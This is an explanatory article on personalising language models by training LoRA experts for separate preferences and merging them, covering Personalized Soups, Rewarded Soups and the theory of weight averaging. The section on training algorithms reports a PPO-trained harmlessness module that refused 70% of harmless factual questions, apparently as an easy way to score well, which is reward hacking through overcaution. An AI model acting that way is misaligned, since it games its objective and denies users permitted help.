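# Personalising language models by merging and combining fine-tuned modules

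## What is combined, and why not train a model for each user

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers, mostly in large matrices. A developer normally serves the same weights to everybody, even though one user may want a two-sentence answer and another a full derivation. Giving each user a full copy of the model would solve this in principle, but it would be far too expensive. In the cheaper methods described here, developers train small sets of extra weights for separate preferences, users or tasks, and then add, average, select or mix those sets to suit a particular person. The shared model underneath is the *base model*, which has usually already learned to follow instructions. A *module* is any separately trained set of weights that a developer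 can add to the base model.

### Training on preferences, and the trouble with an average

Developers shape an assistant's behaviour largely with human comparisons: a rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarises the standard procedure, developers collect such comparisons, fit a *reward model* to the pooled judgements and then optimise the language model against its score. The reward model is a second network that gives a number r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) writes out separately for each type of person i:

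P(i prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(rᵢ(x, y₁) − rᵢ(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for differing from the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves. If π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability under the starting model, the loss for a pair in which the rater preferred y₁ is

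−log σ(β log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)))

so training raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the scaled log-ratio does the work of a reward.

In ordinary use both methods drop the subscript i and fit everyone at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a population in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. A Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled choices gives directness an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The optimum of the penalised objective then multiplies the odds of a direct answer by e to the power 0.41/β. At β = 0.1 that is a factor of about 58, so a model that started out giving each kind of answer half the time ends up direct about 98% of the time, and the 40% who prefer caveats rarely get them. An even split yields an advantage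 of zero, the same as if nobody had a preference.

Sometimes no compromise between users' preferences is acceptable to all of them. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes a test bed of 60 simulated raters in three equal groups, who want answers of 20–35 words, detailed answers of 60–90 words, or formal answers of 40–60 words. A 45-word compromise suits only the third group. The test bed was designed to create this conflict, so it doesn't show how often real users disagree this sharply. For evidence about real users, *Hidden Consensus* cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, which found that preferences about model behaviour are subjective and depend on context.

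The obvious fix is to give the reward a third argument, the user. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the aim as finding, for each user u, the model whose answers have the highest expected r(x, y, u). They say the main obstacle is that one person's interactions are often too few to learn from. This is why there is interest in learning from people with similar tastes, and in modules that many users can share.

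### The LoRA adapter

Nearly all the modules in this literature are LoRA adapters. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight and leaves the developer with a second model as large as the first. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + sBA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is a small number such as 8, and s is a fixed scaling factor, set to α/r in the original paper, where α is a constant. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the adapter initially changes nothing. Training updates only A and B.

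A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, the two thin matrices hold 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Developers adapt many such matrices in a model, so a whole adapter contains millions of numbers, but it is still small compared with the model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 on two kinds of matrix. At that size, a hundred adapted versions and the base model take about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

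A correction this small can mostly match full fine-tuning on datasets of modest size. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested ranks from 1 to 512 on open-weight Llama and Qwen models. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction sets but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The experiments measured prediction loss and correct answers, not user satisfaction. Still, capacity is unlikely to limit a personal adapter, because one person's history is tiny compared with the datasets tested.

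The difference between fine-tuned and base weights is the *delta*, Δ, also called a task vector; for a LoRA adapter it is sBA. An *expert* is a model or module trained for one preference or one reward, and an *expert library* is a fixed set of experts that all users share. A *merge coefficient*, λ, is the number that multiplies a module's weights when a developer combines experts. It is different from a *preference weight*, which is how much the user cares about one reward relative to the others. A user who cares equally about brevity and warmth may need unequal merge coefficients, for example because the brevity expert has a much larger delta.

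With several rewards, there is a *Pareto front* instead of a single best model. The front is the set of models for which no reward can rise without another falling. If four models score (0.8, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) on brevity and warmth, the last is not on the front because the second beats it on both. The choice among the other three depends on the user. The case for combining modules depends largely on whether changing the coefficients produces models on or near the front without a training run for each one.

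### Merging, routing and mixing outputs

Take n experts built on one base model, with deltas Δ₁ to Δₙ. *Merging* combines their weights before the model runs:

M = W + λ₁Δ₁ + … + λₙΔₙ

The result is one ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the models merged into it. The simplest rule for combining modules is weighted addition. Other rules first resolve conflicts where modules change the same weight in opposite directions. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call a shared starting point the most important single factor in whether one can move in a straight line between two sets of weights without passing through models that perform badly.

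*Routing* keeps the modules separate and lets the coefficients depend on the input, so λᵢ becomes λᵢ(x) and may change from one token to the next. The modules have to stay in memory, and the developer needs a router, an extra component that computes the coefficients.

Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and *mix the outputs*. Each expert computes probabilities for the next token, and the system takes their weighted average, λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ. The experts' weights don't have to be compatible, but generating each token requires n passes through the network instead of one.

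*Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) compared all of these on Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion weights. The study used ten LoRA experts, each trained on a cluster of related tasks, and measured the loss on 256 tasks without giving the system the task's identity. A trained router had the lowest loss, close to that of an ideal selector that was given the task, followed by mixing outputs. Merging did worse than either, even with learned coefficients. Merging in equal parts did better than a single adapter trained on all the tasks together, but better than little else.

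That ordering may not carry over to personal preferences. A router can usually infer the task from the prompt, whereas a preference for short answers applies to most of a user's queries, so fixed coefficients can express it. But not all preferences are that uniform. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, strengthened shared directions of change inside users' adapters and measured how the loss changed. On two tasks where the model predicted which labels a user would choose, differences between queries from the same user accounted for 82.7% and 61.3% of the variation in that change.

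### What a combination of modules has to beat

The simplest alternative to fine-tuning is a system prompt, which is text that the model reads before the conversation. An instruction such as "Answer in under fifty words" needs no training and takes effect immediately. A developer can also have a model summarise the user's history in a short profile and put that in the prompt. With retrieval, the system stores the user's past texts, looks up the ones most relevant to the current request and adds them to the input.

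These are serious competitors. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% for personalised over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark built from users' own past labels, ratings and texts, and LaMP began as a study of retrieval. But *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) notes that profiles lose information in the summarising and that retrieval can bring in irrelevant records. Gârbacea adds that prompts can guide surface behaviour but struggle to reshape how a model reasons. This is plausible, but Gârbacea's position paper offers no experiment to support it.

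At the other extreme, each user has a private module. The standard version, One PEFT Per User (OPPU), trains an adapter from scratch on one person's history. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. In the configuration Sui and colleagues tested, each adapter has 4.19 million numbers, as many as 64 of the matrix pairs worked out above. At two bytes per number, that is 8.4 megabytes per user, or 8.4 terabytes for a million users, which a large company could store without much trouble.

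Training an adapter for each user is harder than serving the adapters. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) points out that OPPU makes repeated passes over each user's entire history, so the computation required grows with the number of users. Serving is manageable because one server can hold many adapters in memory and run them in the same batch. Engineers at Amazon describe such a system in *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI* (Maddix Robinson, Saupe and colleagues, 2026). However, Hu and colleagues note that once a developer folds an adapter into W, batching requests that need different adapters becomes awkward. A merge made for one user has the same problem unless the system keeps it as a separate delta.

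Much of a user's private adapter may also not be specific to that user. Sui and colleagues took 32 directions of change learned from one group of users' adapters, 0.8% of the available dimensions, and found that 54.1% to 67.9% of other users' adapter updates lay along them, against 0.78% for random directions. Some of this overlap probably reflects the task more than the people, because directions derived from random partitions of matching size also captured a good deal, though 14.3 to 21.0 percentage points less than those derived from real users. Whether the overlap comes from the task or the people, training every adapter from scratch repeats much of the same learning.

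Developers can also use an adapter and retrieval together. *Fast and Accurate* (2026) describes systems that train an adapter on a person's full history and also retrieve from that history. Beating the unadapted model is therefore a weak test of a combined module. The module should also beat that model when it is given a good prompt and the user's own texts.

### How assistants personalise in 2026

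The large consumer assistants rely on text for personalisation. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps as possible sources. OpenAI says elsewhere that relevant information from old conversations may be added to new ones, much as custom instructions are. Since June 2026, a more capable background process has kept these memories up to date. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it updates a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to record that the user went.

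Similarly, Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude's memory as a set of topics that the user can read, edit and delete, alongside a retrieval search over past chats. Venkatachary (2026) writes in Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* that a user's emails and photos often exceed Gemini 3's million-token window by orders of magnitude, so the system selects and condenses what seems relevant, which Google calls "context packing". Google also says the feature works with every model in Gemini's menu. This is simple with text but would be much harder with adapters, because each adapter fits only the base model it was trained on.

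None of the three companies describes training weights for an individual user. OpenAI may train on personal accounts' chats if the user allows it, and Google trains on Gemini prompts and responses, but this improves the models that everyone shares. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) calls prompting the most widely deployed form of personalisation. One attraction of prompting is surely that a user can read a stored sentence and delete it, which nobody can do with a preference encoded in an adapter. But stored text can also cause failures. Venkatachary reports that Gemini may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them.

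### The order of work

A developer who wants to use modules instead, or as well, first trains them. Personalized Soups (2023), for instance, trains one expert for each preference. The developer then needs a rule for combining the modules without destroying what each has learned, and has to find the right mixture for each user. Users cannot be expected to supply merge coefficients, and the developer may have only a handful of a user's comparisons from which to infer them. Finally, the developer tests the combined model against the prompt and the private adapter, and checks whether it has lost general ability or begun to answer requests that the base model would refuse.

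## Training one expert for each preference

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of personalising a language model by combining experts for different preferences. Earlier that year, Rewarded Soups had averaged the weights of models trained on different rewards. Jang and colleagues applied weight averaging to preferences that contradict each other. Many later libraries use their method with a step or two changed.

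### Building the library

They picked three dimensions of an answer, with two opposed preferences in each:

- Expertise: an elementary school student can easily follow the answer, or only a PhD student in the field could.
- Informativeness: the answer is concise, or it is very informative and leaves out no background.
- Style: the answer is friendly and funny, like a close friend, or it is unfriendly.

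A simulated user holds one preference from each dimension. The base model was Tulu-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

For the expert in concise answers, the larger Tulu-30B, prompted to be concise, wrote two answers to each of 10,000 prompts. GPT-4 then picked the better answer in each pair, comparing them only on conciseness. No human labelled anything at this stage, so "concise" here means what GPT-4 judged concise.

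Jang and colleagues then trained a reward model on these labels. When both answers in every pair were attempts at concision, the reward model was less robust in the next stage. They therefore added a neutral answer and a negative one, so that the training data included large differences as well as small ones. Each prompt then had four comparisons: the better concise answer over the other, a concise answer over the neutral one, a concise answer over the negative one, and the neutral answer over the negative one.

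Finally, Tulu-7B generated its own answers to the same prompts, and the reward model scored them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model, raised the probability of the high-scoring answers. Both the reward model and the expert used LoRA, and training went through the prompts once.

To serve a user who wants simple, concise and friendly answers, the system takes a weighted sum of the three matching experts' parameters. Because the coefficients add up to 1, this is the same as adding the three weighted deltas to the base model. With equal coefficients, each expert contributes a third of its delta. A user can get the concision expert's full delta only by giving up the other two preferences.

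### What separate training saves

Three pairs of preferences make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations but need only 6 experts. Jang and colleagues then added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 and required training only two more experts. In general, d dimensions with two options each give 2ᵈ combinations from 2d experts, so ten dimensions would give 1,024 combinations from 20 experts.

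Jang and colleagues also built a competing approach, Prompted-MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning), a single model that takes the user's three preferences as instructions in the prompt. The reward model scores each answer three times, once per preference, and PPO uses the average as the reward. Training covers all eight combinations of preferences.

Prompted-MORL trains one model, where Personalized Soups needs six. The amount of training grows exponentially only if that model has to be trained on every combination of preferences, as Jang and colleagues assume. A later joint method, *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025), doesn't enumerate combinations. It samples preference weights during training and mixes the rankings for each dimension in those proportions, so that one model learns to respond to any weights.

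The more lasting saving comes when preferences are added. When the two new styles were introduced, Prompted-MORL had to be retrained on all 16 combinations, while the six old experts stayed as they were. But adding modules can still weaken the merged model on the old preferences, so existing users get a somewhat different model. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) first combined modules for helpfulness and harmlessness on the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. The merged model scored 1.39 and 3.59 on the two reward models. After modules for psychological support and honesty were added, without retraining the old ones, those scores fell to 1.01 and 2.67. Both were still well above the base model's 0.25 and −2.27, and the two new preferences improved too.

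### How the judges voted

Jang and colleagues compared six methods on 50 open-ended prompts, each with all eight combinations of preferences. For each pair of answers, a judge decided which was better on each of the user's three preferences, and the method that was better on more of them won. The win rate leaves out ties. GPT-4 judged 400 comparisons for each pair of methods, and 24 crowdworkers judged about 240.

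| Method | Average win rate, GPT-4 | Average win rate, humans |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.23% | 55.29% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Imitating the answers GPT-4 had picked | 52.99% | 52.20% |
| Base model with the preferences in its prompt | 51.68% | 44.74% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57% | 46.71% |
| Base model alone | 44.04% | 42.36% |

GPT-4 ranked Personalized Soups first, while the human judges ranked Prompted-MORL first. When the two were compared directly, Personalized Soups won 53.04% of the decided comparisons under GPT-4 (174 to 154) and 43.79% under the humans (67 to 86). Neither result is strong evidence of a difference. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as the humans' would occur about one time in seven, even assuming independent verdicts, and one at least as uneven as GPT-4's would be more likely still. Merging separately trained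 experts seems to have worked about as well as joint training, and possibly a little worse by human judgment.

The comparison with prompting matters more for deciding whether to build a library, but the human data are inconsistent. The main results give Personalized Soups a 62.5% win rate over the prompted base model, while the counts for the separate combinations add up to 92 wins and 75 losses, or 55%. The reported rates and counts also disagree for several other pairs. Averages recomputed from the counts are about 54% for Personalized Soups and 57% for Prompted-MORL, so Prompted-MORL still ranks ahead, but the advantage of Personalized Soups over a plain prompt may be small.

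Jang and colleagues also used the 50 test prompts to choose which training checkpoint to test, keeping the one with the highest average reward. This favours the trained policies over the base model and the prompted base model, which had no checkpoints to choose from.

On the 16 combinations, Personalized Soups beat the retrained Prompted-MORL in 59.06% of decided comparisons. GPT-4 was the only judge, and it had already leaned towards Personalized Soups on the original eight. Some of the sample outputs were flawed. Asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the simple, concise, friendly merge ended with "Don't be a herhang goiter, just eat the banana!" The simple, informative, unfriendly merge ended by saying it was happy to help with anything else, so most of the unfriendliness was lost.

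Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which answers were more helpful in general, without mentioning the user's preferences. Ordinary RLHF did best, as expected, since it was trained on general preferences. Personalized Soups and Prompted-MORL stayed close to the base model, and the prompted base model did much worse than the rest. The merged experts therefore lost little general helpfulness compared with the base model, but their users miss the improvement that RLHF would have added.

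### Which preferences deserve an expert

Jang and colleagues wrote their six preferences by hand. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) criticises this and similar work for defining people's preferences along a few simplistic axes, and *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) lists the choice of dimensions as a significant open challenge. The scoring rubric in *FaST* (2025) nonetheless still uses the old axes of expertise, informativeness and style. If a benchmark uses the same axes as the library, it can't reveal a preference that both leave out.

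One response is to build more experts. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, trained one expert for each standard evaluation metric in three tasks, producing libraries of 16 to 29 experts. The story-writing library, for example, has experts for imagery, dialogue quality, surprise and reading level. This approach is convenient because the rewards already exist, but the number of experts overstates the range of preferences they cover. The library for summarising radiology reports includes four variants of BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, and few users have separate preferences about BLEU-3 and BLEU-4. Shen and colleagues did test the range by including simulated users whose wishes no reward in the library explicitly represents.

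In *Spectral Souping*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained three experts for each Big Five personality trait (high, medium and low), 15 in total, for a sleep-coaching assistant. They found that performance drops sharply when the library of experts shrinks below a minimum size. In tests with simulated users, their method beat the Personalized Soups baseline, even after they had tuned that baseline's merge coefficients.

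A developer can also learn the preference dimensions from data. According to Shen and colleagues, *LoRe* (2025) learns reward components from the choices of many users, then infers how much weight each person gives them. This should capture preferences that no designer thought of. But the learned components are probably harder to interpret, because they may not have obvious names, such as "concise", that a developer could put on a slider for users.

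Researchers can also define a rich set of preferences without training an expert for each one. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, defined a space of psychological and behavioural dimensions, gathered 1.3 million preference examples and trained models that take a representation of the user as input. This approach is closer to Prompted-MORL than to Personalized Soups.

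### Opposed preferences

If concise and detailed are opposites, training an expert for each seems wasteful. A developer could train only the concise expert and give it a negative coefficient for users who want detail.

Liang and colleagues tested whether training on opposite preferences produces opposite deltas. They used DPO to train one model on a dataset of human comparisons on helpfulness. They then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in every pair and trained a second model, which learned to be unhelpful. They did the same for harmlessness. Cosine similarity is 1 for deltas that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for exact opposites. Across three base models, the similarity between opposed experts' deltas ranged from −0.47 to −0.71, so negating one expert's delta would miss some of what the other had learned.

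Their solution was to train both and subtract, which gives a single module, Δ₊ − Δ₋, whose coefficient a user can raise, lower or make negative. On the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, adding only the positive deltas gave a helpfulness score of 1.45 and a harmlessness score of 1.27, while using the subtracted modules raised these to 2.00 and 3.25. Part of that gain may come simply from a larger change to the weights at the same coefficient. If two deltas are equally long and have a cosine of −0.7, their difference is about 1.8 times as long as either.

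Subtraction also assumes that the preference lies on a line with the base model somewhere in the middle. That is plausible for length but less so for style, because sassy, sarcastic and unfriendly are three different ways of not being friendly. A user in the middle of a scale may also want something specific that two extremes don't produce when they cancel out, which is a reason to train medium-level experts like those of Chow and colleagues.

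### One reward or a blend

Personalized Soups trains each expert on one reward and ignores the rest. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show with a small example why this can miss the best compromise. Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and there are two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best model for r₁ is (1, 1) and the best for r₂ is (3, −1). For a user who cares equally about both, the average of these two experts is (2, 0), with a mean reward of −3.5. The best model for this user is (2, −0.6), with a mean reward of −2.6. The average differs from it because r₂ penalises errors in y four times as heavily as r₁ does, and neither expert's training took account of this.

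If one expert is trained on 60% r₁ and 40% r₂, and the other on the reverse, they end up at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their average is (2, −0.58), almost exactly the optimum.

In experiments with language models, Xie and colleagues measured hypervolume, the area of reward space that a set of models covers, which grows as the Pareto front moves outwards. For helpfulness against harmlessness, blended experts reached 1.24 and single-reward experts 1.06. Blended experts also scored higher on the other five pairs of rewards tested. Their method also pushes the merged model away from its starting point, so blending may not account for all of the improvement. The evaluation used only reward models and GPT-4.

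Blending has two drawbacks. First, a user with a strong preference now falls outside the range of the experts. With 60/40 blends, someone whose preference weights are 0.9 and 0.1 needs merge coefficients of 2.5 and −1.5, which extrapolate well beyond the trained experts. Less even blends, such as 80/20, reduce this problem. Second, the experts are less modular. Every expert's reward includes a share of every other reward, so adding a new reward changes all the blends, and a developer who follows the recipe strictly has to retrain the whole library. Separate experts were attractive partly because they were easier to maintain, and this retraining removes that advantage.

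*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) supplements single-objective experts, which it extracts from existing fine-tuned models, with merged experts for particular mixtures of objectives, such as an even split between two.

### The training algorithm

PPO takes more compute than DPO. In tests by Liang and colleagues, a Rewarded Soups baseline built with PPO took 31 hours on eight H100 chips, while training their own four DPO models took 4 hours on the same hardware.

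They also built their modules with both PPO and DPO. On Llama 3.1, PPO gave higher reward scores than DPO, 2.47 against 2.00 for helpfulness and 5.93 against 3.25 for harmlessness. But the PPO version refused 70% of a set of harmless factual questions, compared with 10% for the DPO version. It seems to have learned to refuse because refusing is an easy way to score well on harmlessness. An expert trained for concision could similarly learn to shorten answers until they are useless.

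Training should also be repeatable, so that a retrained expert fits the coefficients already in use. Across three random seeds, the DPO deltas were nearly identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. The individual PPO deltas had cosines between 0.87 and 0.93, but subtracting the opposed pairs lowered this to between 0.2 and 0.3. PPO probably moves the positive and negative models in a common direction that has little to do with the preference, so subtraction removes this stable part and leaves mostly noise.

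DPO needs pairs of answers, which can be chosen using any reward. For one of their libraries, Shen and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from the base model and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Their main libraries use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which also samples several answers to each prompt but reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each expert is a rank-16 adapter trained for 100 steps on 600 to 1,600 inputs, far fewer than the 10,000 prompts used in 2023. Shen and colleagues repeated the radiology work with DPO and with another reinforcement learning algorithm, RLOO. In all three cases, mixtures fitted to simulated users beat an equal-parts merge of the same library. This suggests that the approach doesn't depend on the algorithm, though it doesn't show which algorithm trains the best experts.

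Training a new expert still requires running the whole language model, even with LoRA. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment* that LoRA saves far more memory than computation; it sped up GPT-3's training by only about 25%. They instead train a small encoder for each preference, and its output steers a frozen language model. This cut the training time per preference by 80 to 90% at similar quality. However, the encoder is a separate network, so a developer can't simply add it into the base model's weights.

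### One starting point

All the experts in a library have to start from the same base model. A developer can shuffle the units inside a network layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained from different starting points may therefore store the same feature in different places, and averaging them position by position then mixes unrelated features. *Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression* (2026) notes that reordering the units to match helps in such cases. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) describes a separate family of methods for carrying deltas from one pre-trained model to another.

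LoRA makes it easy to start every expert from the same model, because a new adapter changes nothing until training starts. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), all the experts also change the same set of matrices. Any preparation the base model needs has to happen before the experts are trained. Liang and colleagues first taught their base model to follow instructions, then trained the four opposed models from that checkpoint. The need for a shared starting point also limits the savings, because a developer who moves to a newer base model has to retrain the whole library or find a way to transfer it.

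Adapters trained from the same base model can still merge poorly. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) trained two ordinary LoRA adapters on the same task from the same base model, with different random seeds. Interpolating between their weights reduced accuracy to 39%. Adapters trained with a modified schedule, designed to make them easier to combine, kept 79%.

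## Why averaging weights works, and where it falls short

Averaging the weights of two good models doesn't always produce a good model. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The settings (1, 4) and (4, 1) both multiply the input by 4, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), multiplies it by 6.25. Averaging changes the result far less when the settings are close together. The settings (2, 2) and (2.2, 1.818) also multiply the input by 4, and their average multiplies it by about 4.01. Experts fine-tuned from the same base model usually have weights that are close together, which is the main reason merging them works at all.

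### Rewarded Soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, set out the method that Personalized Soups later applied to contradictory preferences. It has three steps:

1. Train one expert for each reward, all from the same base model.
2. Choose merge coefficients that are not negative and add up to 1. In the original recipe, the developer tries many sets of coefficients and keeps the merge that scores highest on the user's reward on held-out examples.
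3. Answer with the merged model.

In joint training, the alternative, the developer trains a separate model on each weighted sum of the rewards. For two rewards, varying the weights in steps of 0.1 takes eleven training runs, while Rewarded Soups needs two.

The method depends on two working hypotheses. Let θᵢ be the weights of the expert trained on reward Rᵢ. The *connectivity hypothesis* is that for every choice of coefficients and every reward Rₖ,

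Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + … + λₙRₖ(θₙ)

The merged model then scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the experts' scores. This is a version of linear mode connectivity, which Song and Zheng define for a single loss: along the straight line between two models, the loss never rises noticeably above that of the worse model. The usual definition is too weak for experts with different rewards, because an expert in concise answers may be terrible at detail, and a merged model could meet the definition while being just as bad at it.

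The *Pareto hypothesis* is that for every model on the Pareto front, there is a merge with the same scores.

If the Pareto hypothesis holds, then for any user whose reward is a weighted sum μ₁R₁ + … + μₙRₙ, some merge is as good as the best possible model. Rame and colleagues call this Lemma 1. If the model with the highest sum were not on the Pareto front, some other model would do better on the rewards and would therefore have a higher sum. So the best model is on the front, and by hypothesis a merge matches it. The lemma doesn't identify the coefficients of that merge or cover users whose preferences are not a weighted sum, such as someone who wants the shortest answer that is still correct.

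Rame and colleagues tested the hypotheses on LLaMA-7B, using PPO and LoRA adapters. For summaries, one reward model measured completeness and the other measured faithfulness to the source. The merged models scored above the straight line between the two experts' scores, as the connectivity hypothesis requires. The front they formed also passed through the point that joint training reached when the two rewards were weighted equally.

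They then compared the full fronts by hypervolume, defined here as the area between the front and an ideal point. Lower is therefore better, the reverse of the convention in the Bone Soups results. Rewarded Soups scored about 8% worse than joint training on news summaries (0.367 against 0.340) and about 1% better on summaries of Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186), and it needed far fewer training runs.

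The conditions were fairly easy, though. Outputs were only 16 to 32 tokens long. The other text tasks, which included answering technical questions and acting as a general assistant, involved little real conflict between preferences, because all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training.

Joint training is also an imperfect standard. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so Rame and colleagues used joint training in its place. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that balancing the objectives' gradients during training gives a better front than either Rewarded Soups or training on weighted rewards. A merge that matches ordinary joint training may therefore still fall short of the best available compromise.

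### Why closeness matters

When two experts have similar weights, the network's output changes almost linearly along the line between them. If f(x, θ) is the output for input x, Rame and colleagues show that

f(x, (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) ≈ (1 − λ)f(x, θ₁) + λf(x, θ₂)

with an error that shrinks as the square of the distance between θ₁ and θ₂. Merging is therefore a cheap approximation to mixing the experts' outputs. In their image-captioning test, mixing the outputs did better, but it took twice the computation.

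Song and Zheng give a related bound for a single loss ℓ and an equal merge of two models:

ℓ(average model) − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance between the models cuts the possible damage to a quarter.

Fine-tuning usually keeps this distance small. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, measured eight fine-tuned versions of an image model. The absolute values in each delta added up to only 1.07% to 1.66% of the total for the base weights. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) adds that fine-tuned models share a long training history and differ only in the final stage. Large networks also have more weights than they need, which makes it more likely that models on the straight line between two good ones will also perform well. None of this guarantees that any two fine-tuned models will merge safely.

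### A good merge can miss the front

The connectivity hypothesis can hold while the Pareto hypothesis fails. Take a model with two weights, x and y, and two losses, where lower is better:

loss 1 = x² + 4y²

loss 2 = 4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²

The expert for loss 1 is at (0, 0) and the expert for loss 2 is at (1, 1). Each has a loss of 0 on its own objective and 5 on the other. The halfway merge, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 1.25 on both objectives. This is half the experts' average loss of 2.5, so the merge easily passes the connectivity test.

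But training on both losses with equal weight would reach (0.8, 0.2), where each loss is only 0.8. The halfway merge is worse on both objectives, so it isn't on the Pareto front. Neither is any other merge of these experts, except the experts themselves.

Averaging falls short because a single coefficient, λ, moves all the weights by the same proportion. Loss 2 is four times as sensitive to x as loss 1 is, so x should move most of the way to the second expert. The reverse is true for y, so y should stay near the first. No value of λ can do both. Rame and colleagues identify this single coefficient as the source of the shortfall in their theory, and suggest combining Rewarded Soups with methods that estimate a separate coefficient for each weight. Those coefficients are hard to estimate for billions of weights.

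They also bound how much a user can lose. Suppose the rewards are quadratic and their curvatures differ by a factor of at most M along any one weight. Let D be what each expert loses on its own reward if the other expert replaces it, assumed to be equal for both. For a user with preference weights 1 − μ and μ, the gap between the best possible model and the best merge is at most

D × μ²(1 − μ)²(M − 1)² / [μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M]

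In the example, M is 4, D is 5 and μ is 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.45. This equals the actual loss, the gap between 1.25 and 0.8. With equal preference weights, the worst-case loss is about 3% of D when M is 2 and 17% when M is 10. When M is 1, the two rewards have the same curvature and the best merge loses nothing. Real rewards are not quadratic, but the approximation is reasonable when the experts are close together.

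### Preference weights are not merge coefficients

Even when the merges do cover the front, the developer has to find the right one. The simplest choice is to set λ equal to μ, so that a user who cares equally about two rewards gets half of each expert. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) describes this as simpler and more efficient than sampling many sets of coefficients and testing them. It can be wrong even with one weight and two well-behaved losses:

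loss 1 = x²

loss 2 = 4(x − 1)²

The experts are at 0 and 1. Every point between them is on the Pareto front, so merging can reach the best model for any user. The best model for someone who cares equally about the two losses is at x = 0.8, with a mean loss of 0.4. A merge with a coefficient of 0.5 is at x = 0.5, where the mean loss is 0.625. This halfway merge is best for a user who gives loss 2 a preference weight of only 0.2.

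The general rule, from Rame and colleagues, is that if each reward curves equally in all directions, the ideal coefficient for an expert is proportional to its preference weight multiplied by its reward's curvature, η:

λᵢ = μᵢηᵢ / (μ₁η₁ + … + μₙηₙ)

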